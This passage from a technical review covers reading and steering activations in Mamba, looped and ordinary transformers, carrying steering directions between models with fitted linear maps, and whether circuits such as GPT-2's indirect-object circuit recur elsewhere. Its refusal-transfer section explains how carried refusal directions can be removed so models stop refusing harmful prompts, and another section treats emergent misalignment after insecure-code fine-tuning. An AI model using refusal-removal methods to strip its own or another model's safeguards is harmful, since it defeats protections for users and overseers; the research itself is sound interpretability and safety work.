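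The state lens beats the residual Jacobian lens on every task, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. On order of operations the scores are 0.795 and 0.460, but the simpler logit lens gets 0.647 from the same residual stream, so more than half of that gap exists because the Jacobian lens works poorly there. On typo correction the scores are 0.706 and 0.303, and the logit lens does no better than the Jacobian lens, so the state seems easier to read for that task. Scrambling the order of the state's coordinates before decoding cut the state lens's scores to between 0.02 and 0.16. On poetry the scrambled version still reached about half the real score, so the poetry result is weak.

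In the other Mamba models, the state lens beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of six tasks in Mamba-1 and in the SISO version of Mamba-3, and on four in the MIMO version. These counts use the better state-lens variant for each task, which slightly favors the state lens. Adding the two readouts beat the residual lens on all six tasks in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and on five in each version of Mamba-3. Wang and Reid don't claim that each difference is statistically significant.

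The state also sometimes retains concepts for longer than the residual stream does. When Mamba-2 is asked what lies across the northern border of the US state that has the Space Needle, the state lens at layer 28 ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top hundred at every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token. But when the question is which month has emerald as its birthstone, "May" appears late in the residual stream and never reaches the state's top hundred, even though the model answers correctly.

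A less selective test gave the models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens could still find among its top five. The state lens found 7.5 in Mamba-1 and 6.7 in Mamba-2, against 2.1 from the residual stream of Pythia 2.8B, a transformer. This doesn't compare the models' memory fairly, because Pythia can retrieve earlier words through attention and doesn't need to keep them at the current token. The count also depends heavily on how many layers have lenses. It was 0.3 for Mamba-1 when only some layers had them.

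### Steering both places

Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba's state with contrastive directions. Wang and Reid steered with lens directions and compared two ways of doing it. The straightforward one is the swap that Gurnee and colleagues used. Its weakness is that it can push the wrong way. If an activation has −2 along the direction for Canada and 1 along the one for Brazil, exchanging the two coordinates lowers Brazil from 1 to −2. Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, always moves towards the target:

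$$\tilde x = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the directions for the old and new words, scaled to length one. In the example, Brazil rises to 3 and Canada falls to −4.

The verbal-report test prompts the model to name a member of a category, such as a country, and an edit succeeds if the new word enters the model's top five predictions. The edits in this table changed both the residual stream and the state in the recurrent models and in Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. In Pythia, they changed only the residual stream.

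| Model | Verbal report, swap | Verbal report, guarded | Correct two-hop answer, guarded | New concept given as the two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 19% | 96% | 4 of 90 | 55 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 34% | 99% | 6 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B (SISO) | 28% | 93% | 0 of 90 | 74 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 21% | 100% | 1 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 61% | 75% | 2 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

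Guarded steering of the state alone also worked, on 258 of 335 trials in Mamba-2 and 662 of 728 in Mamba-3. Random directions of equal size succeeded on none of the Mamba-2 trials and at most 10 of the Mamba-3 trials, so the effect depends on the chosen directions. The guarded edits and the swaps differ in size, so comparing them doesn't show which method is more efficient.

The two-hop answers mostly did not change to match the replacement. When the researchers replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer was "Isaac", but all four recurrent and hybrid models answered "Newton". This might be expected from a direction chosen for how strongly it makes the model output a word, because a hard enough push produces that word whatever the question. Wang and Reid list this kind of competition between the pushed word and the right answer as one of several possible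 causes, but don't test any of them.

The recurrent architecture probably didn't cause the failure, since Pythia failed in the same way. These models are also weak at the task, since before any edit the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, and Pythia answered 19. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a 70% success rate, is much more capable, so we can't attribute the difference in success rates to architecture.

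Where steering was applied still mattered within a model. In Mamba-3, guarded steering of the state alone produced the requested two-hop answer in 16 of 90 trials, including one where the unedited model already gave that answer. Steering the state and the residual stream together never produced it. In Mamba-2, steering the residual stream worked better, with 12 successes against 2 for steering the state.

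It is also unclear how much Mamba-2 relies on the state content that the lens reads so well. Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from the state at each token across the middle layers, and the model kept all 37 of its initially correct answers. The residual stream may also hold the same concepts, or the lens may find traces that the model hardly uses. Removing lens directions from the residual stream left 22 of the 37 answers intact, but one control that removed a matched amount of variance also left 22, and another control left 26. So neither ablation is good evidence that Mamba-2 depends on the directions that the lens finds.

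### Models that reuse their layers

A looped transformer keeps the residual stream and the attention heads but runs the same layers more than once before giving an answer. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, and its developers trained it so that the output of every loop can be decoded into a prediction. Huginn-0125 repeats a four-layer core, sixteen times in these tests, and feeds the encoded input back in each time. Wang and Reid treated each run of a layer as a separate layer, which let them fit the lens with the original code.

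The first attempt aimed every lens at the final output, as in an ordinary transformer, and in Ouro it returned only punctuation for the first three loops. It failed because of the boundary between loops, where each loop turns its results into a form close to a word prediction and the next loop converts that back into its own internal form. The lens's single averaged matrix can't capture these conversions. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because a lens carried a concept across 39 layers of an ordinary transformer but lost it over a similar distance between two of Ouro's loops. When a separate lens was fitted to the end of each loop, the content reappeared. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, words such as "footwear" appeared in the first loop and "Italy" appeared in the second.

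Editing had a related problem, because later loops could undo a change made in an earlier one. Swapping a concept in loops two through four gave the intended answer in 38% of 192 trials, close to the 42% for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Editing one loop alone gave between 21% and 29%. In failed trials that edited only the second loop, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to first because the later loops had recomputed it. Editing only the fourth loop failed for a different reason. By then the original answer was too well established for the swap to replace it.

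A wider edit was harder to undo. Removing one concept's direction from the second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing ten directions left only 6 correct. Removing ten directions for random words left 87 to 97% of answers intact across the models in the study.

In Huginn, by contrast, content stays readable through all sixteen repetitions, but each lens works only within about two repetitions of the point it targets. Edits have the same limit. Editing the last window of repetitions had as much effect as editing all of them, and editing the window before it changed the answer as intended only 3% of the time.

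Huginn's content lasts because the model receives its input again at every repetition. When the researchers cut off that input from the eighth repetition, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition. When they substituted the input from a different prompt, the final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. So a steering vector added once to Huginn's stream competes with a fresh copy of the prompt at every repetition.

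These are single models that differ in size, training and design, so the study can't show which difference caused which behaviour. Its claim that the lens can't detect content that isn't affecting the next word also seems too strong. The researchers based this on asking the models to bring an absent concept to mind and finding no trace of it. But the lens is a fixed average over other texts, so it should pick up a concept that isn't affecting the next word if the model stores it along the same direction as one that is. Gurnee and colleagues saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where "orange" appeared in the lens while the model copied an unrelated sentence and concentrated on citrus fruit.

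### Steering Mamba at a named layer

In a February 2026 study, Sunku Mohan and colleagues multiplied selected activations at one layer of Mamba. To find these activations, they rebuilt an attention-like matrix from the layer's state-space parameters. This matrix estimates how strongly each token influences later ones, and they used it to compute a weighted sum of the layer's hidden states. They then selected the parts of this sum that varied most with the step size $\Delta$ and zeroed them out to see whether next-token predictions got worse.

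Parts whose removal lowered performance by more than 2% got the larger multiplier, and parts whose removal changed it by less than 2% in either direction got the smaller one. The second group can include parts that hardly matter, which may be why the selection kept most of the layer.

In Mamba-130M, steering raised accuracy from 84% to 92% on a test of finding a fact in a long text, and from 66.7% to 76% on question answering. The evidence that the chosen layer is a bottleneck is less solid. Disturbing the selected activations raised perplexity on factual prompts, by 46% for continents and 475% for capitals. The paper's headline increase of 394.1% matches one of its nine relations, the original network of a television programme, while the average is about 200%. Because the method disturbs most of a layer, large increases are unsurprising. A modified Mamba also did better after retraining,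 but it included seven changes at once, so the gain doesn't show that the bottleneck was the cause.

The method is mechanism-level because it targets a specific layer and a parameter, $\Delta$, that a transformer doesn't have. It also resembles steering because it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The procedure carried over to other recurrent models, but each needed its own search for the layer, so the choice of layer 20 is specific to Mamba-130M. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's finding that Mamba represents names linearly at layer 39 is also specific to the model they studied.

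### Where the information is kept

A probe or steering vector works regardless of which component computed a concept, but it has to be applied where the model stores that concept. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream gives access to nearly everything the model stores, because the keys and values that later tokens look up are computed from the stream at earlier positions. Adding a vector to the stream at every position therefore also changes what attention retrieves.

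That shortcut fails in a recurrent or hybrid model. When Wang and Reid injected a concept and asked the model to name it, injecting into the recurrent state worked on 49 of 101 trials in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. Injecting into the residual stream worked on 6 trials in Mamba-3 and none in Nemotron. The injections were large, and the prompt supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so this isn't evidence that the models notice interference unprompted. But a researcher who had steered only the stream would have concluded that Nemotron can't report an injected concept. Nemotron also has a third store, the keys and values of its attention layers, which the study's lenses didn't cover.

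To use a direction-based method on a new architecture, a researcher needs to know which stores carry information from one token to the next and which computations refresh them. This is much less than a circuit requires, and the researcher can usually get it from the model's equations. The equations don't show how much the model relies on each store. To measure that, the researcher has to edit each store separately and use random vectors of equal size as controls.

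## Can a direction found in one model be carried into another?

A direction found in one transformer can often work in another if researchers first fit a map between the two models' residual streams, using texts that involve the concept. If the texts are unrelated to the concept, the effect shrinks or disappears, and in one study random vectors did about as well as the mapped direction. This method transfers the direction itself (object transfer), whereas most of the steering experiments described so far rebuilt it from scratch.

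### Fitting a map between two models

To fit the map, a researcher records both models' residual streams at the last token of the same prompts, at one layer in each model. The first model's vectors become the rows of a matrix $X$ and the second's become the rows of $Y$, after the researcher subtracts each model's average vector. Ridge regression then looks for a matrix $W$ that turns each row of $X$ into the matching row of $Y$, with a penalty $a$ on large entries:

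$$W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + a\|W\|^2 = (X^\top X + aI)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

A steering direction $d$ from the first model becomes $dW$ in the second, where $W$ is the map between them and vectors are rows. Without a map, a direction would fit the second model only by chance. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* puts a vector from LLaDA into Llama 3 without a map.

The regression includes a penalty because data are scarce. To map Llama 3.1 70B onto a smaller model, it predicts each number in the smaller model's vector from 8,192 numbers. With fewer than 8,192 prompts, infinitely many matrices can fit the data perfectly, and the penalty favors one with small entries.

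Adding $a$ also shrinks the fitted $W$. Suppose each model's stream is a single number, the second model's number is always three times the first's, and two prompts produce 1 and −1 in the first model. Then $X^\top X = 2$ and $X^\top Y = 6$, so with $a = 1$ the fit gives $W = 6/(2 + 1) = 2$, when the true value is 3. Ten times as many prompts of this kind would give 60/21, or about 2.86.

### Refusal, correctness and sentiment in 11 models

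Armstrong and colleagues fitted such maps for the 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned transformers, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their basic map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. They then added unlabelled prompts relevant to each direction and measured how much this helped.

The researchers transferred three things between models. The first was the refusal direction, computed by contrasting 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. They added it to the target model's activations, usually at the middle layer, and counted how many of 64 harmless prompts the model then refused.

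The second was a correctness direction, computed from 50 labelled questions as the mean activation on right answers minus the mean on wrong ones. The predicted answer to a multiple-choice question is the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction. The tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA. The third was a probe that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

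For refusal and correctness, the score compares the carried direction with the target's own:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E$ is the refusal rate or the accuracy and $E_0$ is its value without any direction. If a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts normally, 52% with its own refusal direction and 29% with a carried one, recovery is 27/50, or 54%. A negative value means that the carried direction did worse than none. The table gives the averages, with plain accuracy for the sentiment probe, where the targets' own probes averaged 89.5% and guessing gives 50%.

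| Map fitted on | Adding refusal | Removing refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

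The refusal test covers only 10 targets (100 pairs) because Mistral 7B refuses just 9% of harmful prompts without intervention. Directions computed from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to add refusal with 102% of the effect of the target's own direction. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 runs and 44% in the worst run. Values can slightly exceed 100% because the carried directions came from activations rescaled to length one, while each target's own direction came from raw activations.

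Model size and family made little difference to how well the refusal direction transferred once the map included task prompts. Recovery averaged 102% both within and across families, and the direction from Llama 3.1 70B recovered 96% in Llama 3.2 1B. When the map included only ordinary questions, recovery depended much more on the target model, ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5 7B to 81% in Gemma 2 2B.

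In one example, the researchers carried Qwen2.5 7B's refusal direction into Llama 3.1 70B and asked Llama for three jobs related to computer programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual with the basic map, but refused when the task prompts were added.

The result for removing refusal is lower because the method removes one direction from every layer, even though researchers estimated that direction at only one layer. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a separate map at each layer, the target models still refused 9% of harmful prompts with the carried directions removed, compared with 8% with the models' own directions removed.

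### What the refusal result shows

The 102% is weaker evidence than it looks for Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanism behind refusal corresponds across models. The added prompts are either harmful or harmless. Any map that fits them well will send the difference between the two groups in one model to the difference between them in the other, and that difference is the refusal direction. This would happen even if the models had little in common beyond separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

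For comparison, the researchers built a refusal direction in the target model itself, using the same 16 prompts of each kind. It recovered 97%, so carrying a refusal direction over from another model saves no labelling.

The basic map gives cleaner evidence about refusal because it was learned without a set of harmful requests. It still recovered 54% (95% interval 37% to 70%), while random directions recovered about 1%. The uncertainty is large, but ordinary questions are evidently enough to map some of the refusal direction between the two models.

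The correctness result is also stronger, because the added prompts contained a mix of right and wrong answers with no labels. For comparison, the researchers used the same unlabelled answers to build a direction inside the target, taking the axis along which the answers varied most. On ARC this did worse than using no direction (−14%), while the carried direction recovered 88%. They estimate that the carried ARC direction does about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. A direction built in the target from 200 labelled questions did better still, at 109%.

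### Why the fitting texts matter

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences with a short calculation. Suppose the two models really do correspond linearly, so that $Y = XA$ plus random noise, for some matrix $A$. Putting this into the ridge formula gives, on average over the noise,

$$W = SA, \qquad S = (X^\top X + aI)^{-1}X^\top X.$$

The target's own direction is $dA$, and the carried one is $dSA$. The matrix $S$ therefore describes how much of each direction survives the fitting. Along an axis where $X^\top X$ has the value $s$, it multiplies by $s/(s+a)$, which is close to 1 if the fitting prompts vary a lot along that axis and close to 0 if they hardly vary. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that remains:

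$$c = \frac{\|dS\|}{\|d\|}.$$

If a stream has two numbers, with $X^\top X = \mathrm{diag}(99, 1)$ and $a = 1$, the prompts vary mostly along the first axis and $S = \mathrm{diag}(0.99, 0.5)$. The direction $d = (0, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0.5)$, so its coverage is 0.5. Adding prompts that vary along the second axis until its entry in $X^\top X$ reaches 99 would raise the coverage to 0.99. Researchers can compute the coverage without any labels from the target.

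Losing length is harmless in itself, because researchers rescale the carried direction before using it. The damage comes when a direction lies partly on a covered axis and partly on an uncovered one. In the same example, $d = (1, 1)$ becomes (0.99, 0.5), which has a coverage of 0.78 and points about 18 degrees away from where it should, if $A$ leaves directions unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle $\theta$ between the two average directions satisfies

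$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and grows if $A$ shrinks this direction more than others.

The bound leaves out noise, which also does more harm where coverage is low. In the example, the noise-to-signal ratio is about ten times as high along the second axis as along the first.

In the experiments, coverage from ordinary questions was 0.88 for the refusal direction and 0.58 for the ARC correctness direction. Adding task prompts raised it to 0.995 and 0.83. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but these didn't help much because the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map had been fitted only on questions.

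Coverage is a condition the fitting texts must meet, but it doesn't predict which pairs of models will work. Under the basic map, its correlation with refusal recovery across pairs was −0.05. Similar coverage can also go with very different recovery on different tasks. With the same map, coverage was 0.64 and recovery 77% for the TruthfulQA direction, while coverage was 0.58 and recovery only 16% for the ARC direction.

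A different measure worked better for choosing a source model. The researchers replaced the target model's activations on ordinary prompts with ones mapped from each candidate source, then checked how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Picking the source that changed them least raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%.

### Maps that failed on a different subject

Coverage also helps explain an earlier puzzle. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps from each of five larger models to each of four small ones. They scored each map by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a map no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA averaged 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions but −3.83 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Maps fitted on GSM8K averaged 0.26 on new GSM8K problems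 but −1.73 on TruthfulQA. For all 20 pairs of models, the maps failed to transfer between the datasets in either direction.

The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate, perpendicular parts of the activation space. The later study by Armstrong and colleagues undercuts that conclusion. One map fitted on nine domains predicted them with an average $R^2$ of 0.47, almost the same as maps fitted on each domain alone (0.48). A single linear map can therefore serve both maths and factual questions if it is fitted on both. It still can't extrapolate to a domain left out of the fitting, since a map fitted on eight domains had an average $R^2$ of −0.62 on the ninth.

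*Thinking in Different Spaces* also tested a stronger intervention than adding a direction. For questions that the larger model got right and the smaller one got wrong, the researchers blended the smaller model's activation with a translated copy of the larger model's. This corrected 25.2% of the TruthfulQA errors and 25.5% of the GSM8K errors on average. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pair of models. How well the map fitted had almost no relation to how many errors it corrected (correlation −0.07).

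### A study in which random vectors did as well

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, by Abdul Rafay Syed, provides the main evidence against targeted transfer. Syed fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 3 3B on insecure code. Afterwards the models often put code into replies to unrelated questions, and he measured misalignment by counting such replies to 115 prompts. Fine-tuning Qwen on secure code produced no comparable direction, so the direction found after training on insecure code reflects what the model learned and isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning.

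Within a model, the model's own direction clearly beat the control vectors in three of the four families. Syed also used ridge regression to map directions from one model to another, testing all 12 ordered pairs. Six transfers worked, each resulting in 13 to 46 fewer bad replies. For example, Qwen's direction cut Llama's bad replies from 79 to 33.

But all six failed at least one specificity control, meaning a control vector achieved at least half of the reduction. In five of the six, both a random vector and an orthogonal one did. Syed concludes that mapped directions influence behaviour without targeting the misalignment.

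The transfer results fit that conclusion. Gemma showed the least misalignment after fine-tuning, but its direction worked in all three other models, while Llama's worked in none.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies use the same kind of map but differ in nearly everything else.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Syed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11, with 1B to 72B parameters | 4, with 1B to 3B parameters |
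| Direction | Harmful minus harmless prompts, in one model | Fine-tuned minus original model, on the same prompts |
| Layer | Middle (three quarters of the way up in one model) | Last |
| Map fitted on | 5,400 ordinary questions, with or without task prompts | A shared set of 115 prompts |
| Size of the added vector | Same for carried, native and random directions | Set by the map, then multiplied by 0.25 to 1 |
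| Outcome | Refusals added to harmless prompts | Unwanted code removed from replies |

Model size can't be the whole explanation. The larger study also tested three of Syed's four models, without his fine-tuning. The two smallest targets in that study, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, recovered 97% and 102% of their own refusal effect when the map was fitted on data that included task prompts.

Differences in vector length are a more likely explanation. In Llama, a random vector as long as the model's own misalignment direction removed at most 2 bad replies, while one as long as the direction mapped from Qwen removed at least 23 at the same layer. Apart from chance, random vectors should differ only in length, so the mapped directions were probably much longer than the native ones. Syed suggests that the target models may be sensitive to disturbance near the misalignment direction, but that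 doesn't explain why random vectors matched to the native direction did so little. Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every vector the same length.

The outcome measure makes the problem worse, because a large push in any direction can stop a model from writing code, as it can stop most other behavior, but is unlikely to make a model politely refuse to name three programming jobs. Syed did require steered outputs to remain coherent, which rules out cases where the model stops writing code only because its output has become incoherent.

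Syed also steered at the last layer and apparently only at the last token of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer, so a change there can directly affect only the first token of the reply. If that token determines whether the reply begins as code or as prose, many different vectors could have the same effect.

The fitting data may explain why the mapped direction did no better than the random ones. Syed's direction is the change that fine-tuning made to a model, and he seems to have fitted the maps on activations from before that change. The ridge fit would then have little information about how the change in one model matches the change in another. Coverage would be low, although nobody has computed the score for his maps. Refusal may also transfer more easily because developers trained all these models to refuse.

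### Other evidence from maps between transformers

Earlier work had already used fitted maps to carry steering vectors between models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used both linear maps and autoencoders (small neural networks), and trained them on each task's own data, the condition under which the later study found that transfer worked best. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* reports that simple linear transformations can align concept directions across language models and let researchers steer one model with another's vectors.

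Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, between models of different sizes. The overall results were good, but some steering vectors lost nearly all their effect. For steering between languages, Gemma 2 2B's own vectors succeeded 31% of the time for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, while vectors carried from Gemma 2 9B succeeded 1% and 2% of the time. Transfer was better for languages that are more common in web text, which is consistent with the coverage argument if the fitting texts contained little Bulgarian or Czech.

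Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's activations with and without step-by-step reasoning and mapped it from Qwen1.5 14B to Qwen1.5 7B. Applying the mapped direction raised the smaller model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1%. They used the same unlabelled questions to find the direction and to fit the map, so the data used to fit the map should have covered the direction well. The two models belong to one family, and their tests across families are only preliminary.

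According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) reports that steering across model families works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such drop in their own two smallest target models when the map included task prompts.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports that Agarwal scored steering by a win rate at a chosen strength. Pinto's results give a reason to distrust comparisons at a single strength. He measured steering in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools, across a range of strengths. In all five cases he could score, the same vector had a larger effect on agents than on chat at one strength and a smaller effect at another. Comparisons between models could also change with the strength chosen.

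Armstrong and colleagues measured refusal at a single steering strength for each target model, the weakest at which the target's own direction made it refuse half of the harmless prompts. When they averaged over all strengths, recovery was 95% instead of 102% with task prompts, and 67% instead of 54% with ordinary questions.

Transfer can also depend on how researchers fit the map. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compares several fitting methods on refusal steering, using the target model's own best steering strength each time, and finds large differences between methods and between model pairs. These results are less uniform than those in the 110-pair study.

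### Do probes and steering vectors carry over equally well?

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker, shows that the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for changing it, though people often use the same direction for both. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

A good probe differs from a steering vector because it accounts for how much examples vary within each group. If the two groups' means differ by (3, 1), a steering vector would point along that difference. If the variance within each group is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1/3, 1). The probe therefore relies mostly on the second axis, where the means are closer but the groups overlap less.

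Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from one extreme to the other:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that adjusts fully for the variance, and a large $\lambda$ gives the plain mean difference.

To compare steering fairly, they measured each direction's effect at the strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

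They then carried both kinds of direction between the models, using the formulas given earlier for steering vectors and probes. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, while the carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The probes did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

This is only weak evidence that models have more in common in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds for strong and weak sharing that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The probes also started near the maximum score, which makes their losses look smaller. On a scale that corrects for this, probes carried to another model kept 65% to 79% of their score and beat steering in nine comparisons.

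The maps may also explain part of the steering losses. The researchers fitted them on neutral Wikipedia text, with no prompts about truthfulness or sentiment. The maps' $R^2$ was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text and 0.13 to 0.47 on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Syed's maps show a similar gap between reading and steering. The mapped directions distinguished fine-tuned activations from original ones with 72% to 93% accuracy in 11 of 12 pairs (23% in the other), but they had little or no steering effect in half of the pairs.

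### Transformers only

Both main studies, by Armstrong and colleagues and by Syed, compare transformers with other transformers, so neither shows that a direction can be carried into a different architecture. Ridge regression needs only paired activations, so researchers could fit the same kind of map between a Mamba model's residual stream and a transformer's. Concepts that Mamba stores mainly in its recurrent state would need a second map, but a transformer has no recurrent state to pair with Mamba's.

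## Do circuits found in one model exist in another?

A circuit found in one model rarely exists head for head in another, although the search that found it usually works again and some steps of its algorithm reappear. A circuit claim combines a list of the components that matter, the algorithm they carry out (what they do, and in what order), and a discovery procedure that another researcher can rerun. The list of components transfers least well, because head 6 of layer 9 in one transformer doesn't correspond to head 6 of layer 9 in another.

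Most of the evidence comes from one small language task, which researchers have studied in GPT-2, Mamba and several newer transformers.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

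Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything downstream, so it can't separate the head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later heads. The researchers developed path patching to separate these effects. They ran the model on each prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. They took one head's output from the second run and passed it only to a chosen receiver, while the other heads kept their original outputs. If the logit difference fell, that route carried information the task needs.

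They worked backwards from the answer, starting with the final logits as the receiver, and found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop. These name-mover heads attend from the last token to the earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to. On average, 59% of their attention went to the indirect object.

The next receiver was the query of these name movers, which determines where they attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected it. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second mention of the subject and make the name movers attend less to the first. They pass on both the subject's identity and the position of its first mention, and the position has the larger effect.

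Earlier in the circuit, two duplicate-token heads attend from the second mention of the subject to the first. Two induction heads also detect the repeated name, using the output of previous-token heads. Overall, the circuit finds the names, detects which one appears twice, and copies the other.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The researchers tested it by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average over prompts with unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.

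Even in GPT-2 small, more than one circuit can account for the same behavior. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little took over. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, for a total of 26 heads. That circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, while a smaller one that left out the backups and two heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1.

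The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the logit differences of the circuit and the model ended up 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out much of what GPT-2 can use for this task.

### Prompts that the algorithm gets wrong

The same study tested prompts that should confuse a model relying on duplicate detection. The researchers mentioned the indirect object again between the two clauses, in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about the subject instead didn't increase errors (0.4%), so the longer prompt wasn't the cause.

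This supports part of the circuit claim, because the model depends on which name repeats. But if GPT-2 followed the algorithm literally, it would eliminate both names and have to guess, and it still chose correctly about 77% of the time. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second mentions of both the subject and the indirect object, a pattern the original analysis didn't cover. The algorithm therefore describes GPT-2 well on the 15 sentence templates used to find it, and less accurately elsewhere.

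Wang and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up. It too has a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them don't attend to either name.

### Searching for the circuit in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeated this kind of analysis on a 48-layer, 370-million-parameter Mamba, the smallest Mamba that does the task well (about 96% accuracy). They used prompts with three names because they found results from two-name prompts misleading. If a prompt introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren and then states that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone, the model should answer "Lucas".

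Three experiments pointed to layer 39. In one, the researchers replaced each layer's input at each token with its value from a prompt with a different name, and layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. In another, they removed each layer's output, and the same two layers again had the largest effects.

The third experiment tested which layers need to move information between tokens. The researchers fed the convolution in every layer inputs from the altered prompt, which also kept the original names out of the recurrent state. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 also appeared in every final set, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them, so it mostly processes tokens separately.

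Layer 39's convolution has separate weights for each token it mixes. The researchers patched these one at a time and found that each name enters the state one token late, through the weights for the previous token. Layer 39 therefore shifts the names itself, but they don't know why.

To test whether the layer represents names linearly, they recorded the input to its state update one token after each name and averaged 50 to 100 recordings per name and position. They then swapped one name for another:

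$$\tilde x = x - \mu_{\text{old name}} + \mu_{\text{new name}}.$$

The edit changed the model's preferred answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Like steering with a contrastive direction, it adds the difference between two averages, so the circuit analysis of Mamba depends partly on a representation-level method.

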